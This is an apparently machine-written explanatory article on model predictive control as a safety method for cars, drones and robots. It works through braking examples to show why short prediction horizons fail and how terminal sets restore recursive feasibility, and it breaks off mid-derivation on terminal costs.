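# Model predictive control as a safety method: how it works, why short horizons fail, and what prediction costs

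## What is model predictive control, and why does it count as a safety method?

Model predictive control (MPC) is a method for steering a machine or an industrial process by computer. At each decision, the computer simulates possible futures over a limited period and picks the best plan that stays within set limits. It carries out only the first step of that plan, then plans again from the system's new state. Engineers also call the method receding-horizon control, because the period it predicts moves forward as time passes. MPC counts as a safety method because the controller can reject a plan that leads to a collision in simulation before carrying it out.

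### From refineries to vehicles

Model predictive control was proposed before computers could run it. Grüne, in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*, traces the idea to a 1963 paper by A. I. Propoi and notes that others reinvented it several times in the same decade. Qin and Badgwell (2003), in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, quote a 1967 textbook by Lee and Markus that already describes the loop of measuring the state, computing a plan very rapidly, applying its first portion for a short time, and measuring again. Industrial use began in the 1970s with two programs. Jacques Richalet in France developed IDCOM, and Charles Cutler, an engineer at Shell Oil in the United States, developed dynamic matrix control (DMC). Skogestad (2025), in *Original work on DMC by Charlie Cutler*, thinks it unlikely that either man knew of the other's work before 1979. Qin and Badgwell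 attribute DMC to engineers at Shell, while Skogestad and Adams (2025), in *Origins of Dynamic Matrix Control*, credit Cutler alone and print his 1969 doctoral proposal. They also reproduce a 2010 email in which Cutler recalls that a strike in 1973 kept him inside the refinery for three or four months. He managed the catalytic cracking department at the time and needed nobody's permission to test his program there. The proposal is good evidence that he had written down the scheme four years before that test.

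Refineries suited early MPC because large chemical processes respond slowly. In Qin and Badgwell's example of a typical plant, the MPC layer computes once a minute, during which a car at 20 m/s would travel 1.2 km. Early controllers also used linear models, and Grüne explains in *Model Predictive Control* (2009) that the algorithms of the 1970s were fast enough for these. Nonlinear MPC drew wide attention in the 1990s, and faster algorithms and hardware then made further applications possible. Grüne cites a 2005 count of more than 9,000 industrial applications in Germany. Qin and Badgwell already mentioned automotive and aerospace uses in 2003, and *Teaching model predictive control* (2022) describes how MPC spread over four decades from chemical process control to power systems, robotics and aeronautics.

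### The parts of the problem

Suppose a car is on a straight road with a stationary obstacle ahead. Its top speed is 20 m/s (72 km/h), and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s each second. The controller is rewarded for speed, so on an empty road it would drive at top speed.

The *state* is a set of quantities that is enough to predict what the system does next. For the car, these are its speed and its distance to the obstacle. The *action*, which control engineers call the control input, is what the controller can set at each step, here how hard to accelerate or brake. A *simulator* is any model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. It may be a few equations, a physics engine or a trained neural network; for this car, school mechanics is enough. A *rollout* is the simulated future that the simulator produces from a sequence of actions. The *horizon* is how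 far ahead the rollouts reach, in steps or seconds.

The controller also uses a cost to compare futures and constraints to rule some out. A *cost* is a number that scores a future, and lower is better; a reward is a cost with the sign reversed. A *constraint* is a condition that a plan must meet to be eligible. The constraints that matter most for safety keep the system out of the *failure set*, the states it must never enter. For the car, the failure set contains every state in which the distance to the obstacle is below zero. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2024) gives other examples from robotics: an autonomous vehicle should never drive off the highway, and a robotic prosthesis should never force a joint past its range of motion.

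With these parts, the planning problem at time $t$ reads:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_k,u_k) \; + \; F(x_N)$$

subject to

$$x_0 = x(t)$$

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k,u_k), \quad u_k \in U \quad \text{for } k = 0,\dots,N-1$$

$$x_k \in X \quad \text{for } k = 0,\dots,N$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $N$ is the horizon in steps, and $k$ counts the steps from the present ($k=0$) into the simulated future.
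- $x(t)$ is the real state, as the sensors measure it now. $x_k$ is the predicted state $k$ steps ahead.
- $u_k$ is the action planned for step $k$. The controller is free to choose these $N$ actions, and everything else follows from them.
- $f$ is the simulator.
- $\ell$ is the stage cost, the price of one step. For the car it is minus the metres driven in that step, so the lowest total belongs to the plan that covers the most ground.
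- $F$ is the terminal cost, a single charge on the last predicted state that stands in for everything beyond the horizon. The car example sets it to zero.
- $U$ is the set of actions the machine can perform. No plan may brake harder than 5 m/s².
- $X$ is the set of permitted states. It excludes the failure set and any other state the designer forbids, such as a speed above 20 m/s.

The condition on $x_k$ applies only at each step of the rollout. Hsu and colleagues warn that anyone using discrete steps must also make sure the system stays safe between them. At 20 m/s with half-second steps, a vehicle travels ten metres between checks.

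Some controllers find the plan by numerical optimisation, which improves a first guess step by step. Others sample many action sequences, simulate each one, and use the best or a blend of the best.

### The loop

Solving this problem once yields a plan. MPC solves it again at every step:

1. Measure the current state $x(t)$.
2. Predict, by running candidate action sequences through the simulator from that state.
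3. Choose the sequence with the lowest cost among those that satisfy every constraint.
4. Execute only its first action, $u_0$.
5. Discard the remaining actions, wait for the next step and return to the measurement.

Let the car travel at 20 m/s with the obstacle 50 m ahead, and give the controller a horizon of 5 seconds. To keep the arithmetic clean, suppose it can replan at any instant. Five of the plans it might simulate look like this:

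| Plan | Outcome of the rollout | Metres covered in 5 s | Eligible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold 20 m/s | Collision after 2.5 s at 20 m/s | – | No |
| Hold for 1 s, then brake fully | Collision after 3 s at 10 m/s | – | No |
| Hold for 0.5 s, then brake fully | Standstill after 4.5 s, right at the obstacle | 50 | Yes |
| Brake at 4 m/s² from the start | Standstill after 5 s, right at the obstacle | 50 | Yes |
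| Brake fully from the start | Standstill after 4 s, 10 m short | 40 | Yes |

A real designer would require a few metres of clearance, which just means moving the edge of the failure set towards the car. Two of the eligible plans tie at 50 m. A passenger comfort term in the objective function would favour the gentler one, but this example breaks ties in favour of the plan that is faster early on. The controller therefore chooses half a second at full speed followed by full braking, and carries out the first part by holding 20 m/s.

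Half a second later the obstacle is 40 m away. Stopping from 20 m/s at 5 m/s² takes 20/5 = 4 seconds and 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m. Every rollout that delays braking any further ends in a collision, so full braking is the only eligible choice. The controller brakes, chooses full braking again each time it replans, and the car stops 4 seconds later without touching the obstacle. The run is safe because the 5-second horizon is longer than the 4 seconds the car needs to stop. With a horizon shorter than 4 seconds, the car could reach an irrecoverable state, from which every sequence of actions leads to a collision even though none has happened yet.

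In this run every prediction was correct, so a plan made once at the start would have worked equally well. Replanning helps when a prediction is wrong. Suppose the first sensor reading puts the obstacle 60 m away when the true distance is 55 m. The best plan based on that reading is to hold speed for one second and then brake. A car that follows this plan without measuring again starts braking 35 m from the obstacle and hits it at about 7 m/s. An MPC controller keeps measuring as the car moves. If a better reading after half a second gives the true remaining distance, 45 m, the controller holds speed for only another quarter of a second before braking, and the car stops in time.

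Control engineers call a plan *open-loop* if it is carried out without new measurements, and a scheme *closed-loop*, or feedback, if measurements keep correcting the actions. Grüne describes MPC as building a feedback controller from the first parts of many open-loop plans. The feedback has to arrive while there is still room to act on it. If the corrected reading had come after a full second, with 35 m left, no plan would have helped.

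### Hard constraints and penalties

Qin and Badgwell write that the limits are included directly in the problem "so that future constraint violations are anticipated and prevented". They rank preventing such violations first among the goals of an industrial MPC controller, ahead of driving the plant to its most profitable settings. Hsu and colleagues likewise treat safety as a requirement for robots that can cause catastrophic harm, so no gain in performance can offset a breach. The formulation above meets this standard because it excludes any plan that passes through the failure set, however low the plan's cost.

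The alternative is to replace the constraint with a penalty for breaking it. Suppose the car's designer sets a fixed penalty for a collision, but the simulator tracks only distance and speed, so a simulated car drives on through the obstacle and continues to earn reward. At 40 m and 20 m/s, with a 5-second horizon, driving on earns 100 points, one for each metre, while braking earns 40. Any penalty below 60 makes the crash the better plan. Doubling the horizon to 10 seconds should make the controller more careful, but driving on now earns 200 points while braking still earns 40, so a penalty between 60 and 160 no longer prevents the crash.

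Setting a very large penalty for breaking a limit works for one car and one obstacle, but less well in a plant with dozens of limits, some more serious than others. Qin and Badgwell recount that process engineers found it increasingly difficult to express what they wanted as relative weights in one cost function. Badly scaled weights could also make the calculation numerically unreliable. And when every limit carries a penalty, the optimiser can breach each of them a little, in proportions that depend on the weights.

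Sometimes no plan satisfies all the hard constraints. Limits on actions rarely cause this, because the controller can always choose a permitted action. Limits on the state also depend on the outside world. If a pedestrian steps out 20 m in front of the car, no permitted braking force keeps the distance above zero, and the planning problem has no solution. Shell's engineers ran into this problem after introducing a variant of DMC in 1983 that wrote all limits explicitly into the optimisation. A sudden disturbance could leave the controller with no permissible plan, and there was no clear rule for what it should do then. Later products ranked their constraints and dropped the least important first. One product, DMC-plus, switches itself off with a warning when a large disturbance makes a particular kind of balance constraint unattainable, though switching off would be of little use in a moving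 car.

All the MPC products in Qin and Badgwell's survey let the user set hard limits on actions. For limits on controlled plant quantities such as temperatures, nearly all of them used *soft* constraints, which permit a violation but penalise its size, and only three offered the option of hard ones. MPC's long industrial record is therefore good evidence that the loop works, but weaker evidence that hard limits on the state work in practice.

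The commercial motive behind that record also matters for safety. Qin and Badgwell explain that the most profitable operating point of a process unit often lies where several limits meet. Richalet argued that better control pays mainly because it lets the operator move the target closer to a limit without crossing it. An early IDCOM installation on a distillation column reportedly earned $150,000 a year by raising the flow of a valuable product. The car likewise uses its predictions to keep driving at full speed until the last metre from which it can still stop. MPC enforces the limits it is given but adds no safety margin, so a designer who wants one has to write it into the constraints or the objective.

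### The contrast with a learned policy

Reinforcement learning instead trains a program, today usually a neural network, by having it try out actions over many episodes and adjusting it so that its actions earn more reward. The result is a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to each state. Forty metres from the obstacle, a trained policy computes a braking force from the distance and speed in a single evaluation, without simulating anything. If training included enough close approaches and a large enough penalty for collisions, the policy may well choose full braking. Training can also reward actions for their consequences minutes later, so a policy can take long-term effects into account.

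A policy used on its own does not check its output against the failure set before acting. Collisions counted against it only during training, as one term in a sum of rewards. The network still outputs an action even when the state is unlike any in its training. Hsu and colleagues note that data-driven methods tend to lack well-understood guarantees and can fail catastrophically in ways that are hard to predict.

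MPC is also a policy in the mathematical sense, since it maps each measured state to one executed action. But the computer calculates that action anew each time, with the limits included in the calculation. If the road authority lowers the speed limit to 15 m/s, the designer changes one number in $X$, and the next plan stays within the new limit. A policy trained only for 20 m/s would need further training or an outside mechanism to enforce the new limit. However, MPC needs a reliable simulator and enough time to run it before every action, and it checks only the seconds inside the horizon.

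## Why can a short horizon lead to a disaster the controller did not foresee?

A controller that checks its plans only up to a horizon can accept a plan that avoids collisions until then but makes one unavoidable just afterward. This can happen even with a perfect simulator, because the controller doesn't check what happens after the horizon.

### Outside the failure set but not safe

Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has not hit anything yet but is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. The drone is outside the failure set, but it is not safe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) call such a state *irrecoverable*, meaning that every possible sequence of actions from it leads into the failure set after a finite number of steps. For systems with random outcomes, they call a state *p*-irrecoverable if even the best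 policy fails from it with probability at least *p*.

A car braking at 5 m/s² from speed $v$ takes $v^2/10$ metres to stop, so it is irrecoverable whenever the obstacle is closer than that. This distance is 40 m at 20 m/s and 10 m at 10 m/s. An engineer can write down the failure set without knowing how the brakes perform, but finding the irrecoverable states requires knowing how the machine moves. Thomas and colleagues therefore ask the engineer only for the failure set.

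A *safe set* is a set $\Omega$ of states, none of them in the failure set, for which some policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$f(x,\pi(x)) \in \Omega \quad \text{for every } x \in \Omega.$$

A system that starts in $\Omega$ and follows $\pi$ never leaves it. An engineer can therefore establish safety for all future time by checking one step from each state in $\Omega$, without a simulation that would never finish. If the car's policy is full braking and $d$ is its distance to the obstacle, the states with $d \ge v^2/10$ form a safe set. Braking shrinks $d$ and $v^2/10$ at the same rate, so the inequality holds until the car stops. This is also the *maximal* safe set, since every state outside it is either a collision or irrecoverable.

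Smaller safe sets are easy to find, but it is hard to find one large enough for the machine to do its job. A parked car, for example, is safe at any distance from a stationary obstacle. Hsu and colleagues point out that a robot confined to such a set never moves, so customers may return it. They also recall early self-driving prototypes that took the off-ramp after failing to merge safely onto a moderately busy highway.

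### The car with a one-second horizon

The car again travels at 20 m/s with the obstacle 50 m ahead, but its horizon is 1 second instead of 5. The simulator is exact, and the controller can replan at any instant. A plan is now eligible if the car does not pass the obstacle within the next second.

| Time | Distance left | Outcome of the one-second rollouts | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50 m | Holding 20 m/s ends 30 m short | Hold speed |
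| 0.5 s | 40 m | Holding 20 m/s ends 20 m short | Hold speed |
| 1.5 s | 20 m | Holding 20 m/s ends right at the obstacle | Hold speed |
| 1.625 s | 17.5 m | Only full braking is eligible; it ends right at the obstacle, at 15 m/s | Brake fully |
| A moment later | Just under 17.5 m | Every rollout ends in a collision | No plan exists |
| 2.625 s | 0 m | – | Collision at 15 m/s |

At 0.5 seconds, a controller with a 5-second horizon starts to brake. The one-second controller holds its speed, because doing so violates no constraint within its horizon and earns the most reward. From then on the car is irrecoverable, yet for another 1.125 seconds the controller still finds a solution each time it plans. After 1.5 seconds, every eligible plan includes some braking, but the controller chooses one that brakes as late as possible. It executes only the first part of that plan, which holds speed, and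 then plans again and postpones the braking.

The controller finds its last eligible plan 17.5 m from the obstacle, because full braking for one second covers 20 × 1 − 2.5 × 1² = 17.5 m. That plan satisfies the constraint even though the car reaches the obstacle at 15 m/s, because the failure set includes only distances below zero. A moment later, even full braking leads to a collision within the one-second window, so no eligible plan remains.

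The same calculation works for any horizon $T$ up to 4 seconds. Full braking covers $20T - 2.5T^2$ metres in $T$ seconds, so this is the shortest distance at which a plan exists at top speed. If the car keeps braking fully after the planning problem has lost its solution, its speed at impact follows from the usual braking formula:

$$v_{\text{impact}}^2 = 20^2 - 2 \cdot 5 \cdot (20T - 2.5T^2) = (20 - 5T)^2$$

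The impact speed is therefore $20 - 5T$.

| Horizon | Shortest distance with a plan | Time spent irrecoverable while plans still exist | Impact speed | Share of the car's original energy left at impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 17.5 m | 1.125 s | 15 m/s | 56% |
| 2 s | 30 m | 0.5 s | 10 m/s | 25% |
| 3 s | 37.5 m | 0.125 s | 5 m/s | 6% |
| 4 s | 40 m | 0 s | 0 m/s | 0% |

Each second added to the horizon lowers the impact speed by 5 m/s, the speed that the brakes remove in one second. With a horizon of $T$ seconds and a speed $v$ above $5T$, there is a band of positions $(v-5T)^2/10$ metres wide where the controller can still find a plan with no collision within the horizon, but the car can no longer avoid a crash. At speeds of $5T$ or less there is no such band, so a one-second horizon is enough for a car that never exceeds 5 m/s.

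Replanning does not help, because each new plan also ignores what happens beyond its horizon. In the standard MPC problem, only a condition on the last predicted state can enforce anything beyond the horizon, according to the dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026). The car's controller has no such condition.

### When the planning problem loses its solution

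A planning problem is *feasible* in a given state if at least one plan from there satisfies all constraints. The controller is *recursively feasible* if feasibility at one step guarantees feasibility at the next, and therefore at every later step. The one-second car lacks this property because it has a feasible plan at 17.5 m but none a moment later. According to the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), replanning does not automatically make a controller recursively feasible.

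The course notes *Recursive feasibility* contain an example small enough to check by hand. The state consists of two numbers that behave like a position $p$ and a speed $v$, and both must stay between −1 and 1. An action $u$ changes them to $p + v + 0.4u$ and $v + u$. The controller plans three steps ahead and starts from $p = -1$ and $v = 1$. If $u$ may range from −0.3 to 0.3, the simulation runs without trouble for as long as anyone continues it. If the range shrinks to ±0.25, the first planning problem has a solution and the second has none. Applying the strongest permitted braking at every step shows why:

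| Step | Position | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.10 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 0.00 |

The first plan ends at step 3, just inside the limit. After the controller executes one action, the horizon reaches step 4, where the position exceeds 1 even under the strongest braking.

The notes also compute the maximal safe set for this system. The calculation starts with the whole square of permitted states and repeatedly removes those from which no action leads to a remaining state. After five rounds the area settles at 2.5875 out of the original 4, so about 35% of the permitted states are irrecoverable. The starting state is one of them, so no controller could have kept the system within its limits, yet the solver still returned a first plan. Lowering the starting speed from 1 to 0.975 would have made the starting state recoverable.

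In that simulation, the solver returned NaN ("not a number") in place of the second action. Other solvers return an error code, sometimes with the last trial plan, which breaks at least one constraint. In either case, the designer has to decide in advance what the machine does next. The impact speeds in the car's table assume that the car brakes fully once the solver fails. If the software ignored the failure and kept the car at constant speed, the car would hit the obstacle at almost 20 m/s.

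Another response is to make the constraint soft, which means that a plan may violate it but incurs a heavy penalty. *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes this for a constraint on the plan's final state, in the hope that a later plan will satisfy the constraint again. This hope is reasonable when the constraint was stricter than safety required. In the car's case, softening the constraint would make the problem solvable again, but the car would still need 40 m to stop, with less than 17.5 m available.

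### A bound on the delay before a violation

In the car example, at most 4 seconds can pass between the last chance to brake in time and the crash. Thomas and colleagues generalise this by assuming that there is a number of steps $H^*$ such that, from any irrecoverable state, every sequence of $H^*$ actions enters the failure set. This rules out irrecoverable states from which failure can take arbitrarily long. The car satisfies the assumption with $H^*$ equal to the number of steps in 4 seconds, because full braking delays the collision longest and lasts at most that long.

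With an exact simulator, this bound determines how far the controller must predict. If an action leads to an irrecoverable state, every rollout that continues for $H^*$ steps from that state contains a violation, so the controller can reject the action. The prediction must also cover the action itself, so a car that replans every 0.1 seconds needs a horizon of 4.1 seconds.

Thomas and colleagues use the assumption to train a policy by reinforcement learning, with a penalty $C$ for violations. So that a simulated car cannot earn back the penalty by driving on through the obstacle, they make failure permanent: once a simulated system enters the failure set, it stays there and pays $C$ at every later step, for ever. They then calculate how large $C$ has to be. Let each step's reward lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and let a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 reduce the weight of a reward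 $k$ steps ahead to $\gamma^k$. Their lemma states that every safe action has a higher value than every unsafe one if

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}.$$

The proof compares the best case after an unsafe action with the worst case after a safe one. An unsafe action can earn at most $r_{\max}$ for $H^*$ steps before the system pays $C$ for ever, which adds up to

$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H^*}) - C\gamma^{H^*}}{1-\gamma}.$$

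A safe action leads to a state from which the system can avoid failure forever, so it earns at least $r_{\min}$ at every step, or $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ in total. We get the lemma by requiring the first total to be smaller than the second and solving for $C$.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty has to exceed about 0.11 per step if $H^*$ is 10, 1.7 if it is 100 and 151 if it is 500. It grows exponentially because discounting multiplies a harm $H^*$ steps later by $\gamma^{H^*}$. Since $H^*$ is measured in steps rather than seconds, the required penalty also depends on the sampling period. For the car, 4 seconds is 40 steps at a sampling period of 0.1 seconds, and a penalty of 0.5 is enough if the reward is scaled to between 0 and 1. At a sampling period of 0.01 seconds, it is 400 steps, and the penalty has to exceed 54.

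Longer delays make the formula impractical. Suppose a drone flies so far out over the sea that its battery no longer holds enough charge for the way back. It may stay in the air for another 15 minutes, which is 9,000 steps at ten decisions a second. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty would have to be greater than $10^{39}$. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.9999 lowers the penalty to about 1.5, but then the algorithm has to learn the value of events much further in the future.

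*Safe Value Functions* (2021) supports the general idea with a related proof that, under mild assumptions, any sufficiently large penalty on the failure set makes the optimal values separate safe from unsafe states. In one worked example, the values became safe everywhere only at a penalty of 111, two orders of magnitude above the reward. Both proofs concern optimal values, and *Safe Value Functions* leaves open whether a finite penalty also guarantees safety for a controller with a limited number of adjustable parameters, such as a neural network.

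Thomas and colleagues also extend their lemma to inexact simulators that predict a set of possible next states, always including the true one. The algorithm values each action by the worst state in its set. If some action's worst-case value is at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, the highest-valued action is safe. The sets have to be large far from the training data, so perhaps no action there reaches this threshold.

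Their experiments use four simulated robots from standard benchmarks: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. Each robot earned reward for moving forward. A violation meant falling over or, for the cheetah, touching the ground with its head. The algorithm trained several neural networks as simulators, ran the current policy in them for 10 steps from states the robot had already visited, and trained the policy on both real and simulated experience. Thomas and colleagues ran each method five times and compared theirs with four earlier safe-learning algorithms that use no simulator, and with two versions of the simulator-based method they had built on. Their algorithm earned at least as much reward as the four simulator-free ones, with a fraction of the violations. A higher $C$ reduced violations further but slowed learning.

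These results support penalising failures in short rollouts more than they support the assumption behind the lemma. Nobody knows $H^*$ for these robots. Thomas and colleagues tried horizons of 5 and 10 steps and kept 10 because it worked slightly better. They also replaced the worst-case value with an average over the learned simulators, which worked better in practice but falls outside the proof. The trained policy does not simulate anything before it acts. They considered MPC for the same purpose, but objected that it may take too long to compute for real-time control and that it optimises reward only within the short horizon.

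### How long a horizon is enough

Two experiments that vary the horizon seem to give conflicting results. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained a neural network, called a safety critic, to estimate whether a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, would stay up for the next $H$ steps. A filter adjusted the policy's action whenever the action would lower that estimate too much. They trained on flat ground, then tested on flat and uneven ground, disturbing the robot with random errors in its actions or sudden shoves.

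| Horizon | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.02 s | Fewer successful runs under strong disturbances |
| 10 steps | 0.2 s | Intermediate; not singled out in the findings |
| 25 steps | 0.5 s | Highest or nearly highest success rate across a wide range of disturbances |
| 50 steps | 1 s | Often overcautious: lower reward and, in some conditions, fewer successful runs |

The weak result at one step fits the car example, since a scuffed foot may not bring the robot down until several steps later, when it may be too late to recover. Ju and colleagues attribute the weak result at 50 steps to the difficulty of training a critic with a long horizon. The labels are noisier, and the network tends to overfit to the training conditions and overestimate risk in new ones. A controller with an exact simulator does not have this problem, so doubling the car's horizon from 5 to 10 seconds would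 not make it brake any earlier. The drawback at 50 steps is therefore evidence about learned predictions, whose errors grow with the horizon, rather than about long horizons in general. The evidence that 25 steps works best is also limited, because it comes from five training runs per setting on one simulated robot. The same paper's list of settings gives a horizon of 5, so it is unclear which horizon Ju and colleagues used in their main comparison.

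Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, found much shorter horizons sufficient. Their agent moved one cell per step through a grid of 6 × 6 or 7 × 7 cells, and could also stop. It learned its route in one layout and was then tested with either new obstacles that blocked the route or a gate that stayed closed until the third step. A shield checked whether the agent's policy was safe for the next $N$ steps. If it was not, the shield recalculated the value of the nearby moves, taking into account which of them it would block.

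With $N = 0$, the agent got stuck in a loop in front of the new obstacles. With $N = 1$ it reached the goal on routes about 6% longer than the shortest, and with $N = 2$ about 5% longer. At the gate, even $N = 0$ led to routes only 7% longer than the shortest. Safety in these tests came from a fallback controller rather than from the horizon. Jin and colleagues assume that the designer supplies this controller and that it is known to be safe. Whatever the value of $N$, their shield replaces every unsafe action with one from the fallback controller. They prove that the agent never violates a constraint if it starts in a state the fallback controller covers. The experiment therefore shows that one step of prediction can be enough to find a good route.

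The grid also leaves out the braking distance that makes the car dangerous. The grid agent can stop at once, so when the obstacles are stationary, every free cell is a safe set on its own. The car carries its speed from one step to the next. A machine that travels at speed $v$ and can slow down by at most $b$ each second needs at least $v/b$ seconds to stop, so its horizon must be at least that long. *Bridging the Gap Between Safety and Real-Time Performance in Receding-Horizon Trajectory Design* (2018) applies the same reasoning to mobile robots. The horizon has to cover the time set aside for planning, followed by a distance longer than the robot's greatest braking distance at its current speed.

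The limits of the actuators matter as much as speed. Suppose rain halves the car's braking to 2.5 m/s², and the simulator takes this into account. The car now needs 8 seconds and 80 m to stop. The 5-second horizon that was long enough on a dry road now leads to a crash at 20 − 2.5 × 5 = 7.5 m/s. A delay in the actuators also adds to the required horizon. If the brakes take half a second to respond, the car needs 4.5 seconds to stop on a dry road.

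When the obstacle moves, being able to stop may not be enough. In robot tests reported in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles* (2024), predicting zero steps or one step ahead delayed collisions only slightly, and longer horizons made them rarer. The robots' joints could brake to a full stop in about 2.9 steps, but robots that relied on braking as their emergency manoeuvre still collided early, presumably because a stationary robot cannot get out of the way. A longer prediction also has to allow for more possible movements of the obstacle. Jin and colleagues calculate that an obstacle able to move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half of either grid, so a controller that avoids all of those cells has little room left.

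In *Stability and feasibility of state-constrained linear MPC without stabilizing terminal constraints*, Boccia, Grüne and Worthmann prove that a long enough horizon is sufficient for linear systems with convex constraints and a quadratic cost that draws the system towards a resting point. For any closed region strictly inside the maximal safe set, some finite horizon keeps the controller recursively feasible and brings the system to rest from everywhere in that region. The required horizon may grow as the region approaches the edge of the safe set, and a controller rewarded for speed drives the car right up to that edge. In *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) obtain a related guarantee by adding a weighted stretch of further predicted steps to the cost. A greater weight extends the guarantee to a larger region.

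A finite horizon can still be too long to simulate. The drone over the sea makes ten decisions a second. If it relied on prediction alone to turn back in time, it would have to simulate 15 minutes of flight, or 9,000 steps, before each decision. Designers therefore usually keep the horizon short and restrict the states in which a plan may end.

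## How can a controller with a short horizon be made safe?

The usual restriction is a *terminal set*, a set of states in which every plan must end. If the terminal set is a safe set, the system can stay out of the failure set for ever from the last predicted state, so the controller does not have to simulate anything beyond it. The planning problem gains one constraint:

$$x_N \in \Omega$$

As before, $\pi$ is the policy that keeps the system inside the safe set $\Omega$. It may use only actions the machine can perform.

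### Why the controller never runs out of plans

A controller with a safe terminal set is recursively feasible, and Grüne describes the proof as quite straightforward. Suppose the controller has found a plan $u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}$ whose predicted states $x_0,\dots,x_N$ satisfy every constraint, with $x_N$ in $\Omega$. It executes $u_0$. It can then put together a plan for the next step without any search:

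1. Drop $u_0$, which the controller has already carried out. The system is now in state $x_1$, as predicted.
2. Keep $u_1,\dots,u_{N-1}$. These actions lead through $x_2,\dots,x_N$, and all of these states passed the check one step earlier.
3. Append the action $\pi(x_N)$. Because $x_N$ lies in $\Omega$, this action is permitted and leads to another state in $\Omega$.

The result is again $N$ actions long, satisfies every constraint and ends in $\Omega$. So if such a plan exists at one step, one also exists at the next, and therefore at every later step.

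The optimiser will often find a better plan than this patched-up one, but safety does not depend on finding it. If the optimiser fails or runs out of time, the controller can carry on with the plan it already has.

### The car with a terminal set

With a one-second horizon and no terminal set, the car hit the obstacle at 15 m/s. The simplest safe set contains only states where the car is stationary in front of the obstacle, so suppose every plan must end at a standstill. The brakes can remove only 5 m/s in one second, so no plan exists above 5 m/s. A car that starts from rest accelerates to 5 m/s and stays around that speed, even if the road is empty for kilometres. If the car is already travelling at 20 m/s when the controller takes over, no plan meets the requirement.

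Simulations of a robot arm show the same trade-off. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) tested a controller that required the arm to be at rest at the end of every plan. The arm never hit an obstacle or a joint limit in the main test, but its tracking cost was always more than 30% above that of the best plan for the whole task. With the less restrictive controllers, the tracking cost was about 15% to 18% above that of the best plan.

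The car does much better with its maximal safe set as the terminal set. This set contains the states whose speed $v$ and distance $d$ satisfy $v^2 \le 10d$. Suppose the car is 50 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s. The best one-second plan holds this speed for half a second, then brakes fully for the other half. It ends at 17.5 m/s with 30.625 m left, which is on the edge of the terminal set because $17.5^2 = 306.25 = 10 \times 30.625$. The controller executes the first part of the plan and keeps holding its speed until the obstacle is 40 m away. Full braking is then the only eligible plan, and the car stops just in time. A controller with a 5-second horizon and no terminal set behaves identically.

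The terminal set replaces four seconds of simulation because its inequality includes the effect of full braking from each speed, calculated in advance. At ten steps per second, the controller now simulates 10 steps per rollout instead of 50, and it could work with even fewer.

| Horizon | No terminal set: impact speed | Standstill required: top speed | $v^2 \le 10d$ required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 15 m/s | 5 m/s | 20 m/s, no impact |
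| 2 s | 10 m/s | 10 m/s | 20 m/s, no impact |
| 3 s | 5 m/s | 15 m/s | 20 m/s, no impact |
| 4 s | 0 m/s | 20 m/s | 20 m/s, no impact |

If the horizon is too short, the car drives dangerously without a terminal set and too slowly with a small one. Driving too slowly is far preferable for a safety engineer because it is easy to notice in testing.

Most practical terminal sets lie between standstill and the maximal set. Suppose a cautious designer uses $v^2 \le 8d$, a set the car also never leaves under full braking. If the car had to satisfy this condition at all times, it would brake at 50 m. But only the end of the plan has to satisfy it, so the car can start braking later and slow down within the horizon. With a one-second horizon it brakes at 45.6 m, with two seconds at 42.5 m, and with four seconds at 40 m. An engineer who cannot find a large safe set can therefore partly compensate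 with a longer horizon, which takes more computation.

### When the assumptions fail

The proof assumes that a first plan exists, that the simulator is exact, that the terminal set is safe and that the constraints stay the same. The table below uses the car to show how much each assumption matters. In every case, the horizon is one second, the car approaches at 20 m/s, and it brakes fully once no plan is left. The terminal set is $v^2 \le 10d$ unless the table gives a different one.

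| Assumption | How it fails | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A first plan exists | The controller takes over with only 35 m left | Collision at 7 m/s |
| The simulator is exact | Rain halves the braking to 2.5 m/s², but the simulator still uses 5 | Braking begins at 40 m; collision at 14 m/s |
| The terminal set is safe | The designer accepts any final state at least 10 m from the obstacle, whatever the speed | The last plan exists at 27.5 m; collision at 11 m/s |
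| The constraints stay the same | A crate falls onto the road 30 m ahead | Collision at 10 m/s |

The designer can rule out an unsafe terminal set before the controller is used. The other failures depend on conditions during operation, and no choice of terminal set removes them entirely, but a set with some margin, such as $v^2 \le 8d$, allows for small errors.

### What the terminal cost adds

A terminal set keeps a system safe but does not ensure that it reaches its goal. Suppose the car has to park at a mark 30 m ahead. The controller minimizes a penalty, which grows by one point for each time step the car is not at the mark and also increases with the fuel used to accelerate. No one-second rollout reaches the mark, so every plan gets the same penalty for being away from it, and the plan with the lowest total is to save fuel by standing still. The car therefore never moves, even though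 it satisfies all the constraints.

The terminal cost $F$ corrects this by charging each plan for what remains to be done after it ends. Grüne gives the condition that makes it work. Within $\Omega$, some permitted action must keep the system in $\Omega$ and lower $F$ by at least the cost of the step:

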